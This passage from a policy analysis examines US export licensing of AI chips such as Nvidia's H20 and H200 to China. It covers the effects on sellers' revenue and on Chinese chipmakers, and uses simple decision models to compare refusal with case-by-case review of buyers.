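It is less useful for a chip that takes several years to develop. A company that starts developing a chip in 2027 to sell in 2030 would face three more annual resets. It could reasonably forecast Chinese chips, since Huawei has published plans for its AI processors up to 2028. But it would also have to predict whether officials would judge that Huawei could make them in commercial quantities.

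Vague terms in the formula would make this harder. Suppose the best Chinese chip has a TPP of 12,000, roughly that of the 910C. If officials interpret a "marginal improvement" as 10%, the limit is 13,200, and if they interpret it as 20%, the limit is 14,400. A company designing a chip with a TPP of 14,000 would need to know which interpretation applies. In Kaplow's terms, the calculation looks like a rule, but its result depends on a standard, because officials have to judge what counts as "marginal".

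Officials could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing the percentage and promising not to lower the limit for several years. Companies would then have a minimum to design for, and could sell more powerful chips if the limit rose. But if officials overestimated China's best chip, the United States would have to keep allowing sales of overly powerful chips until the promise expired.

Even a precise formula would cover only one of the decisions a sale depends on. BIS would still have to approve the buyer, and China would have to allow the import. In November 2026, China was still not allowing large-scale imports of licensed H200s.

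## What refusal and approval do to sellers and to China's chip industry

Nvidia and other critics argue that refusing licences costs American chip companies revenue and sends their customers to Chinese rivals. Supporters of refusal answer that American companies have plenty of other buyers, and that Beijing was determined to build its own chip industry anyway.

### Companies whose customers were listed

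*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, is the most detailed study of sellers. It uses a commercial database of suppliers and customers to identify American companies whose Chinese customers BIS had put on the Entity List, the Military End-User List or the Unverified List. It then compares each seller, over the three years before and after a listing, with companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers.

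For the effect on share prices, they looked at 156 suppliers and 250 listings between 2010 and 2022. They estimated how each share would have moved with the wider market and compared that with what happened. In the 20 days after a listing, the suppliers' shares fell by 2.5% on average relative to the estimate. That was worth $857 million for the average company:

$857 million × 156 = $133.7 billion

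The paper gives the total as $130 billion. It also reports effects on the companies' business:

| Outcome | Estimated effect of a customer's listing |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 8.6% lower |
| Operating profit | Lower by a quarter of the affected companies' average |
| Employees | 6.6% fewer |
| Capital spending | No significant change |
| New Chinese customers | 60–68% fewer |
| Customers in the United States | No significant change in number |
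| Share of customers in allied Asian countries and the European Union | No significant change |

The suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, ending 50–75% more of these relationships. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that companies feared further controls, or worried that an unlisted customer would pass goods to a listed one.

The $130 billion is a fall in market value, which reflects investors' expectations about future profits, so it is not comparable with a year's lost sales. Most of the data come from before the October 2022 chip controls. A company with a listed customer could still sell the same product to the rest of China, whereas Nvidia lost almost the whole Chinese market for its best chips at once. But Nvidia has probably had more eager customers elsewhere during the AI boom than most of the companies in the study had.

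CSIS's *Collateral Damage* draws on the study to argue that affected companies are not finding new buyers. Capital spending did not change, which is some evidence against the further claim that lost sales stop companies from investing. This does not settle the matter for chip designers, because their main investment is research, which American companies mostly record as a running cost rather than as capital spending.

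A reply to one of the paper's authors, in CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, accepts that controls reduce profits but argues that American companies' position relative to foreign competitors matters more. On this view, the worst outcome is for other countries' companies to supply China while American ones cannot. Crosignani and colleagues found signs of this. Non-American suppliers of the listed Chinese companies increased their revenue after the listings, especially those based in countries allied with the United States.

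### What Nvidia lost

When the US government imposed the H20 licence requirement in April 2025, Nvidia (2025) told investors to expect charges of up to $5.5 billion for unsold stock and supply contracts. The final charge was $4.5 billion. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect, but could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the following quarter.

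Adding the charge to the lost sales would count some of the damage twice. The charge covers what Nvidia had spent or promised to spend on chips it no longer expected to sell, and the lost sales are the revenue some of those chips would have earned.

Nvidia's later results show how little it recovered after Washington began approving licences. The table covers its Hopper-generation data-centre chips, which include the H20 and H200:

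| Quarter ending | Hopper sales to China | Nvidia's total revenue | US policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $4.6 billion | $44.1 billion | H20 needs a licence from 9 April |
| July 2025 | None | $46.7 billion | H20 sales halted until July |
| October 2025 | About $50 million | $57.0 billion | H20 licences approved in August |
| January 2026 | About $10 million | $68.1 billion | H200 moves to case-by-case review |
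| April 2026 | None | $81.6 billion | H200 licences granted from February |
| July 2026 | Under $0.9 billion | $96.2 billion | H200 licences in force |
| October 2026 | $2.4 billion | $115.8 billion | H200 licences in force |

The January 2026 figure is the roughly $60 million of H20 revenue that Nvidia earned under the August 2025 licences minus the $50 million from the quarter before. The July 2026 figure is an upper limit, because Nvidia said only that these sales were less than 1% of its data-centre revenue.

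Licence refusals explain Nvidia's empty quarter in mid-2025, but not the three empty quarters that followed. According to VectorShift, which publishes summaries of earnings calls, Nvidia said that large H20 orders "never materialized" in the quarter to October 2025 because of geopolitical issues and stronger competition in China. In May 2026 Nvidia still did not know whether China would allow any H200 imports.

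Approval also led to a loss for Nvidia. In the first half of its 2027 financial year, which ended in July 2026, the company took a $0.4 billion charge for excess H200 stock and supply contracts. It said that the Chinese government had restricted sales of the chip and that demand had fallen. Nvidia has also had to absorb the 25% tariff because it could not pass any of it on to customers.

*Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that licensed sales peaked in the quarter that ended in October 2026 and that Nvidia then stopped shipping. The company's forecast for the next quarter assumes no revenue from AI chips for Chinese data centres, according to *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn* (Wraight, 2026).

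Jensen Huang put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year. At the pace of its best quarter, Nvidia would have sold $9.6 billion of licensed chips in a year, about a fifth of that. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Huang was describing what Nvidia might sell if it could offer more competitive products. His estimate also reflects sales lost to American refusal only if Beijing would have let Chinese companies buy the chips.

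### Selling the chips to someone else

Losing a Chinese order costs Nvidia little if another customer will pay the same price for the chip. The H20 was hard to sell elsewhere because Nvidia had designed it for China and other customers could buy faster chips. In the quarter to July 2025, Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China. That was about 25% of the value it had been unable to ship in the previous quarter, and it allowed Nvidia to reverse $180 million of the earlier charge.

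The H200 is a better test because Nvidia sells the same chip around the world. In November 2025 Nvidia said cloud providers were sold out and customers were fully using the Nvidia chips they had. In August 2026 Nvidia was still short of some supplies, and Global News' *Nvidia data centre revenue more than doubled to $89B amid AI spending* (2026) reports that it warned of memory shortages. In such a market, one might expect an American cloud company to buy any H200 that China did not.

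The write-down on H200s suggests this did not always happen. By 2026 most of the systems Nvidia shipped used its newer Blackwell chips, so the shortage was probably worst for those. Nvidia can switch scarce memory and factory time to another chip if it learns early enough that a sale is off, but it cannot turn a finished H200 into a Blackwell. The cost of refusal therefore depends partly on timing. During a shortage, a ban may cost Nvidia very little if it knows before production starts, but a sudden ban leaves it with stock to write off.

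Nvidia's annual accounts show how much the AI boom outweighed the loss of Chinese business. The figures in Nvidia's *Segment Information* go by where the customer has its headquarters, so they include chips that Chinese companies bought for use abroad, as well as products other than AI chips:

| Financial year ending | China and Hong Kong | United States | China's share of total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
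| January 2024 | $12.3 billion | $31.5 billion | 20.2% |
| January 2025 | $25.0 billion | $77.5 billion | 19.2% |
| January 2026 | $19.7 billion | $149.6 billion | 9.1% |

Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers fell by $5.4 billion in the last of these years, while its revenue from American customers rose by $72.1 billion. Most of that growth would presumably have happened without the controls, so it did not "replace" the Chinese sales in the sense that Crosignani and colleagues meant. But the growth makes it hard to argue that the controls left Nvidia short of money for research. Smaller companies without such growth may be in a very different position.

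### Whether refusal speeds up Chinese chipmaking

A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has more reason to buy from Huawei, which then has more money and users to help it improve its chips. Crosignani and colleagues found that listed Chinese companies switched suppliers in this way. After being listed, they lost American suppliers and formed new relationships with Chinese ones, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Controls on dual-use technology between 2007 and 2019 led Chinese companies to produce "more high-quality innovations", according to another study described by the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank (CEPA).

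Neither finding is specific to AI chips. A company can quickly find a new supplier of ordinary components, but replacing an H200 takes advanced factories, fast memory and years of software work. The number of suppliers also does not show whether the new ones were as good as the old ones.

Investors seem to have thought that Chinese chipmakers would gain if Nvidia were shut out of China. In August 2025 Nvidia warned that it might be "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market if it could not make a competitive chip that Washington would approve. Fortune (2025) reported that shares in SMIC rose 10.4% the next day and those in Cambricon, which designs AI chips, rose 15.7%. One day's trading is weak evidence, and Beijing was discouraging H20 purchases at the time, so investors may have been responding to Chinese policy as much as to American policy.

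Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. In 2014 China set up a national fund to invest in chipmaking, and its Made in China 2025 plan, published the following year, called for replacing foreign components with domestic ones. Huawei announced the Ascend 910, the forerunner of the 910C, in 2018, a year before BIS put the company on the Entity List and four years before the broad chip controls.

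These dates show that the October 2022 controls did not start the self-sufficiency policy, but the controls may still have made companies take it more seriously. Before 2022, a Chinese internet company could support self-sufficiency in principle and keep buying from Nvidia because its chips were better. Once the US government could cut off those chips at any time, buying some from Huawei became a sensible precaution.

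Whether imports hold back Chinese chipmakers also depends on how many chips they can make. Suppose that Chinese companies want 2 million AI chips in a year and domestic factories can make 800,000. If the United States allows 600,000 imports, buyers still want another 1.4 million, so the factories can sell everything they make. But if they could make 1.8 million, the same imports would leave them with 400,000 unsold chips:

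1,800,000 − (2,000,000 − 600,000) = 400,000

As long as China's chipmakers are limited by how much they can produce, refusing export licences for American chips mainly leaves Chinese developers short of computing power. Refusal could still raise the prices Huawei can charge and encourage it to build more factories, which may increase output later. The controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory counteract this by making it harder for China to expand production.

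### Estimates of Chinese output

Forecasts of Chinese output in 2026 are as hard to compare as the estimates of Huawei's output in 2025. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend range. Each 910C contains two dies, so 1.6 million would be enough for 800,000 chips of that type. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese chipmakers hoped to triple their combined output of AI processors in 2026.

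These were plans, and factories often fall short of them. Output also depends on how many of the chips work and whether Huawei can get enough high-bandwidth memory. Some of the dies may come from Huawei's stockpile of chips made in Taiwan, in which case sales could rise without any improvement in Chinese manufacturing.

China's progress looks smaller when measured by computing power than by number of chips. Chris McGuire, the former US official who criticised the H200 approvals, estimated in a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations that the total computing power of Huawei's output would be about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 and 4% in 2026. Huawei could make more chips each year and still fall further behind, because Nvidia was growing faster. McGuire wrote the analysis to argue for keeping the controls, but his estimate does not conflict with Bloomberg's report.

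The forecast for the 910C can also be compared with the American chips on offer. At a TPP of about 12,000 each, 600,000 of them would provide as much computing power as 455,000 H200s:

600,000 × 12,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 455,000

By May 2026 BIS had approved nearly twice that many H200s and comparable AMD chips. If Beijing had let them all in, they could have taken a large share of the market it wanted Huawei to fill.

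### What developers say about Chinese chips

Developers have had more trouble training models on Chinese chips than running finished ones. The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips. After persistent technical problems, according to the report, the company used Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. DeepSeek did not publish its own account.

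Huawei has shown that large training runs on its chips are possible. In a May 2025 paper, its researchers described training a model with 718 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. They reported using 30% of the chips' theoretical peak speed. An outside developer might not do as well, because Huawei's engineers know the hardware better than any customer does and the company has an interest in advertising it.

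Part of the difficulty is software, because most AI developers have written their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and have to adapt and retest them before using Huawei's Ascend chips. Nvidia has told investors that openly published models, including DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, could reduce demand for its products if developers mainly run them on competitors' chips. Each Chinese developer that switches to Huawei makes it easier for others to follow, because the switch produces working code and experienced engineers.

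### Beijing's limits on American chips

Since mid-2025 the Chinese government has restricted purchases that Washington was willing to allow. This began in July, when the internet regulator complained about Nvidia's H20 chip. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. In November Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres would have to use domestic AI chips, and that those in early construction would have to remove foreign ones.

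The H200 met similar resistance, with most of the licensed chips reportedly held up in Hong Kong. Technical standards give Beijing another way to limit purchases. Nvidia's August 2026 filing describes a Chinese action plan that endorses standards for how much computing power a data-centre chip provides per watt and per unit of memory bandwidth. To comply with American limits, Nvidia had slowed the H20's processor but kept its memory fast. Measured by TPP, the H200 provides about 5.6 times as much computing power per unit of memory bandwidth as the H20. If China set a minimum for that ratio, a chip slowed to meet American limits could fall below it.

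Some of these restrictions were partly a response to American policy. The complaints about the H20 cited calls in Congress for tracking features. Howard Lutnick had also said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology, and the Financial Times reported that Chinese leaders found this insulting. When a government approves a sale and says it is meant to create dependence, the buyer's government has a good reason to refuse it.

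### Whether approval keeps China dependent

The argument for keeping China dependent on American chips is that Chinese developers with access to good ones will keep writing software for them, which leaves Huawei with fewer customers. The size of the orders for which suppliers sought licences gives this argument some support, because it suggests that Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips.

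But their preference had a limited effect because Beijing controlled the imports. American licences were available for much of the time between August 2025 and July 2026, yet licensed sales to China came to less than $1 billion. Huawei had a protected home market whether Washington refused licences or approved them. Refusal kept the H20 out for about three months in 2025, and Beijing then held back large-scale purchases for much longer.

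The $2.4 billion of sales in the quarter to October 2026 suggests that Beijing was willing to allow some imports. It may have been letting in enough chips to relieve the worst shortages while reserving most future demand for Chinese suppliers. Approval would then add to China's computing power without much reducing its purchases from Huawei, which is nearly the opposite of what supporters of the dependence argument intend.

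A longer period of reliable approvals might work better. Chinese officials had seen Washington stop H20 sales and then allow them again within months, so they had little reason to believe that H200s would stay available. But dependence gives the United States leverage only if Washington might one day cut off the supply, and Beijing's restrictions help China prepare for that.

### Controls, subsidies and the AI boom

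American export controls, Chinese industrial policy and the worldwide boom in AI spending all affected the same companies at the same time. Nvidia's revenue doubled in the year to October 2026, but its accounts do not show whether it would have grown faster with open access to China. The method Crosignani and colleagues used helps little here, because no other company is similar enough to Nvidia to serve as a comparison.

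The causes are even harder to separate in China. Huawei might sell more Ascend chips because Chinese developers could not buy Nvidia's, because officials told them to buy Chinese, or because everyone needed more computing power. The sales figures would look the same in each case. Researchers could learn more by comparing AI chips with products that Beijing also subsidises but Washington has never restricted. If Chinese suppliers gained market share equally quickly in both, industrial policy would be a more likely cause than the restrictions. The comparison would still be rough, since few products are as hard to make as an advanced chip, and Huawei does not publish how many AI chips it produces.

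## Comparing the mistakes of refusal and of review

Officials have to decide on a licence before they know what the buyer will do with the chips, so they may approve a sale that ends up serving the Chinese military or refuse one that would have stayed civilian. Case-by-case review leads to more mistaken approvals than a presumption of denial does, but fewer mistaken refusals. Refusing a licence also costs American companies sales and may help Huawei.

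Simple arithmetic can help compare the two policies. The probabilities and values in the examples below are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for Chinese chip buyers.

### The break-even point

The comparison depends on five quantities:

- *q* is the chance that a buyer diverts the chips
- *s* is the chance that a check catches a diverter in time to prevent the harm
- *H* is the harm if a diversion succeeds
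- *B* is the benefit of the sale to the United States
- *C* is the cost of checking the buyer

A diverter escapes the check with a probability of 1 − *s*, so the expected harm from a sale is *q*(1 − *s*)*H*. Approval is worthwhile if the benefit, minus the cost of checking, is greater than this:

*B* − *C* > *q*(1 − *s*)*H*

*q* < (*B* − *C*) ÷ ((1 − *s*)*H*)

Suppose a sale is worth 10 units, a check costs 1 and a successful diversion does 100 units of harm. If checks catch 30% of diverters, officials should approve sales when *q*, the probability that a buyer will try to divert the chips, is below 9 ÷ 70, or about 13%. If checks catch 80%, the limit rises to 9 ÷ 20, or 45%.

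The formula assumes that officials can measure benefit and harm on the same scale, that refusal causes neither, and that each buyer acts independently and would behave the same way under any policy. It also counts the full benefit of sales that a check stops, and assumes that checks never flag an honest buyer. If officials lose the benefit of every sale they stop, and wrongly flag a share *f* of honest buyers, the limit becomes:

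((1 − *f*)*B* − *C*) ÷ ((1 − *f*)*B* + (1 − *s*)(*H* − *B*))

With *f* at 5%, the limits in the example fall to about 12% and 31%.

The estimate of harm matters even more. If a diversion did 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, the simple formula's limit for the weaker check would fall from 13% to 1.3%. Two officials who agree completely about a buyer could therefore still disagree about the licence because they estimate the harm differently.

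Doctors face a similar choice when they decide whether to treat a patient, test first or do nothing. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two probabilities that separate these options. The same method gives three options for a chip sale, using the fuller formula and the same illustrative numbers:

| Best choice | If checks catch 30% of diverters | If checks catch 80% |
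|---|---|---|
| Approve without checking | *q* below 5.5% | *q* below 2.1% |
| Check, and approve buyers that pass | *q* from 5.5% to 11.7% | *q* from 2.1% to 30.9% |
| Refuse without checking | *q* above 11.7% | *q* above 30.9% |

With weak checks, case-by-case review is the best policy only for a narrow range of buyers.

### What a passed check is worth

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 buyers would divert their chips, so *q* is 20%. Checks catch 30% of the diverters and wrongly flag 5% of the honest buyers. The buyers that pass then include 140 diverters and 760 honest companies:

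140 ÷ (140 + 760) = 15.6%, or about 16%

A pass has lowered the risk only from 20% to 16%. If checks catch 80% of diverters, only 40 of them pass:

40 ÷ (40 + 760) = 5%

Once officials have completed the check, approval is worthwhile if the remaining risk is below *B* ÷ *H*, which is 10% in this example. Of the two checks, only the strong one brings a passing buyer's risk below that threshold.

Failing a check is better evidence than passing one. The weak check flags 60 diverters and 40 honest buyers, so a flagged buyer has a 60% chance of being a diverter.

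The share of checks with bad results does not show how good the checks are. BIS cited a rate of 19.5% in its Russia-related checks as proof that they worked. But if checks wrongly flag 5% of legitimate buyers, they would flag 20% of all buyers either by catching 80% of diverters when a fifth of buyers are diverters, or by catching 30% when three-fifths are. The chance that a buyer who passed is a diverter would be 5% in the first case and about 53% in the second.

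Officials can also require more than one reviewer to approve a sale. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares organisations where two reviewers must both approve a project with organisations where either can approve it alone. Requiring both approvals lets through fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones. It is more useful when bad projects are common or costly.

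In the example, a second weak check would lower the risk from 16% to 12%, but would nearly double the share of honest buyers refused, from 5% to almost 10%. These figures assume that the reviewers make mistakes independently. But the departments that review chip licences rely on much of the same information, so a well-hidden owner could fool them all.

The chance of catching a diverter also depends on how much time reviewers have. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler pressed BIS staff to speed up H200 approvals. Quicker reviews shorten the wait for a licence, but they may also catch fewer diverters.

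### How buyers respond to inspections

A buyer may be less likely to divert chips if it expects to be caught. Researchers study this using inspection games, mathematical models of an inspector with limited resources and another party that may gain by breaking the rules. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to work on arms control in the 1960s and describes its later use in auditing and environmental surveillance.

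In the basic model in Avenhaus (2004), *Applications of Inspection Games*, the inspected party obeys if its chance of escaping detection is below:

1 ÷ (1 + gain from cheating ÷ penalty if caught)

If a check catches 30% of violations, the penalty has to be more than 2.3 times the gain to deter cheating. If it catches 80%, a penalty of just over a quarter of the gain is enough. For a Chinese chip buyer, the main penalty is losing access to American goods. That threat is weaker if Beijing is already blocking the goods.

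Inspectors can do better by committing to a plan. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) considers an inspector with a fixed number of visits to spread over a longer period. If the inspector commits to a suitable random schedule, the other party obeys as long as visits remain. BIS could promise to inspect a random share of licensed data centres, but it could not keep that promise in mainland China without help from China's Ministry of Commerce.

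A buyer that knows when an inspection has happened can also wait until afterwards to cheat. Avenhaus models one inspection during a fixed period and a thorough one at the end that is certain to find any violation. If the first inspection catches 80% of violations and causes no false alarms, his formulas imply that the penalty must be at least 56% of the gain from cheating for the whole period to deter cheating. If the buyer cannot tell when the first inspection happens, 45% is enough. Secrecy helps much less if that inspection catches only 30% of violations, lowering the minimum penalty from 77% to 74%.

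BIS is in a worse position than the model assumes, because Chinese buyers usually know when officers are coming and no final inspection is certain to find a violation.

### Deciding whom to check

BIS also has to decide which buyers to check. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, studied how to give one item to one of several applicants when each knows its own merits, checking them costs money and applicants cannot pay for the item. They found that the best method is to choose a default recipient and a threshold:

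1. If every other applicant's claimed value, minus the cost of checking it, is below the threshold, the default recipient gets the item without a check.
2. Otherwise, the official checks the applicant with the highest claimed value after subtracting that cost, and gives it the item if the claim is true.

For chip licences, this suggests concentrating checks on buyers whose results could change the decision, instead of giving every buyer the same light review. However, the model assumes that checks are always accurate and that applicants' merits are independent. *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (2022) points out that it also assumes officials know how likely different applicants are to be good choices. Officials know much less than that about Chinese chip buyers.

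*Optimal Allocation With Ex Post Verification And Limited Penalties* (2017) considers officials who can check claims only after handing over the item and can impose only limited penalties. It finds that, with many applicants, the best method is to shortlist everyone above a threshold and some of those below it, then choose at random from the shortlist. Always choosing the applicant with the most impressive claim would encourage exaggeration. BIS has a similar problem after shipment, because it can punish a buyer that lied but has little chance of getting the chips back.

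### How fusion changes the terms

Military-civil fusion raises *q* by giving civilian companies more reasons to work with the military. It also lowers *s*, because a company can take on that work after passing a check.

*Timely inspection and deterrence* describes a "critical time", the longest that a violation can go undetected before the inspection fails in its purpose. Many of the PLA's AI requests had deadlines of three to six months. If an officer visits a data centre once a year at a random time, the visit has about a 25% chance of falling during a three-month military project. Even if the officer would recognise the project 80% of the time, the overall chance of catching it would be only 20%:

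0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2

If fusion raised *q* from 20% to 30% and lowered *s* from 80% to 20%, the risk after a passed check would rise from 5% to about 27%.

Nuclear treaties show that strong verification is possible. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reports that, in each of the three main categories of nuclear arms control treaty, the strongest widely used verification system has had no known major failures. Some violations may have gone undetected.

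Avellar and Grunewald note that inspectors failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s partly because they focused narrowly on facilities. An end-use check at a declared data centre could likewise miss military work elsewhere.

Fusion also links the risks of different buyers. If 20 independent buyers each have a 5% chance of diverting chips, the chance that at least one does so is:

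1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

If a single state instruction could reach all 20, the chance of any diversion might be lower, but a diversion could be much larger. The partly linked case below assumes a 3% chance of an instruction that every company obeys, plus a small independent risk that brings each company's total to 5%:

| | Chance of at least one diversion | Chance that all 20 divert | Average number of diverters |
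|---|---|---|---|
| Independent buyers | 64% | Almost zero | 1 |
| Partly linked buyers | 36% | 3% | 1 |
| Fully linked buyers | 5% | 5% | 1 |

Linking the buyers does not change the average number of buyers who divert chips, but it matters if 20 diversions at once would do more than 20 times the harm of one, for example by giving the military enough chips for a project that no single buyer could support. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s by November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If 20 companies had that many, one instruction to all of them could lead to the diversion of about 200,000 chips.

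A good record is also less reassuring when risk is linked, because years without a diversion would show little about how the companies would respond to an instruction they had not yet received.

Beijing has given a single order to several companies before, as when its internet regulator told them to stop buying Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D. But it is much easier to make companies stop buying a chip than to make them secretly give computing power to the military. Chinese officials also sometimes treat buyers separately. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that they let in the first H200s under their own case-by-case import licences. The partly linked case is therefore probably the most realistic of the three.

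### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats both mistakes as final, but a wrongful refusal is usually easier to correct. BIS can license the same buyer a year later, although the buyer may have switched to Huawei by then. As Phillips-Robins and Tan point out, BIS cannot recall chips it should not have approved, and they may run for years.

Approvals would be easier to reverse if chips stopped working unless the seller renewed a digital licence. Ansari says such licences still need research and development, and Chinese officials who already worry about backdoors would probably object.

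The formula also assumes that refusal prevents all the harm, but a refused buyer may smuggle chips or use Chinese ones. Let *r* be the share of the harm that a diverter would still cause after a refusal. The limit then becomes:

*q* < (*B* − *C*) ÷ ((1 − *s*)(1 − *r*)*H*)

If *r* is 50%, the limit for the weaker check doubles from about 13% to 26%. Small orders probably have a higher *r* because they are easier to smuggle.

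Harm may also come from adding to China's total computing power, whoever owns the chips. If every sale does *T* units of this harm, the original formula becomes:

*q* < (*B* − *C* − *T*) ÷ ((1 − *s*)*H*)

When *T* is 5, the limit for the weaker check falls from 13% to 5.7%. When *T* is 9 or more, better checks cannot make a sale worthwhile, even to a buyer certain to be honest.

### Where each policy comes out ahead

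The best policy depends on the chip, the size of the order and the buyer:

| Sale | Main consideration | Policy that probably comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Chips no better than those China makes in large numbers | Buyers have close substitutes | Review, with light checks |
| Small orders of better chips for established civilian companies | Smugglers could supply similar quantities | Review |
| Chips for the Chinese operations of companies based in allied countries | The parent company is outside China | Review |
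| Chips for new companies with unclear owners | A visit and an ownership search can expose some front companies cheaply | Refusal until the buyer passes both |
| Large orders of chips well beyond China's own, especially for cloud companies | Potential harm is high, customers change and buyers' risks are linked | Refusal |
| Chips for buyers with known military customers | *q* is high | Refusal |

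The case for refusing large orders is the most open to dispute. Jensen Huang argues that China's military would not rely on American chips. Someone who accepts this would use a low value for *H* and might approve 75,000 H200s for a cloud company. Someone worried mainly about China's total computing power would refuse the same order even if every customer were civilian.

Officials who take neither view would need much better checks to justify approving such an order. They would need regular access to the cloud company's customer records and a credible way to cut off further deliveries, and the first delivery would have to be small enough that losing control of it would do limited harm.
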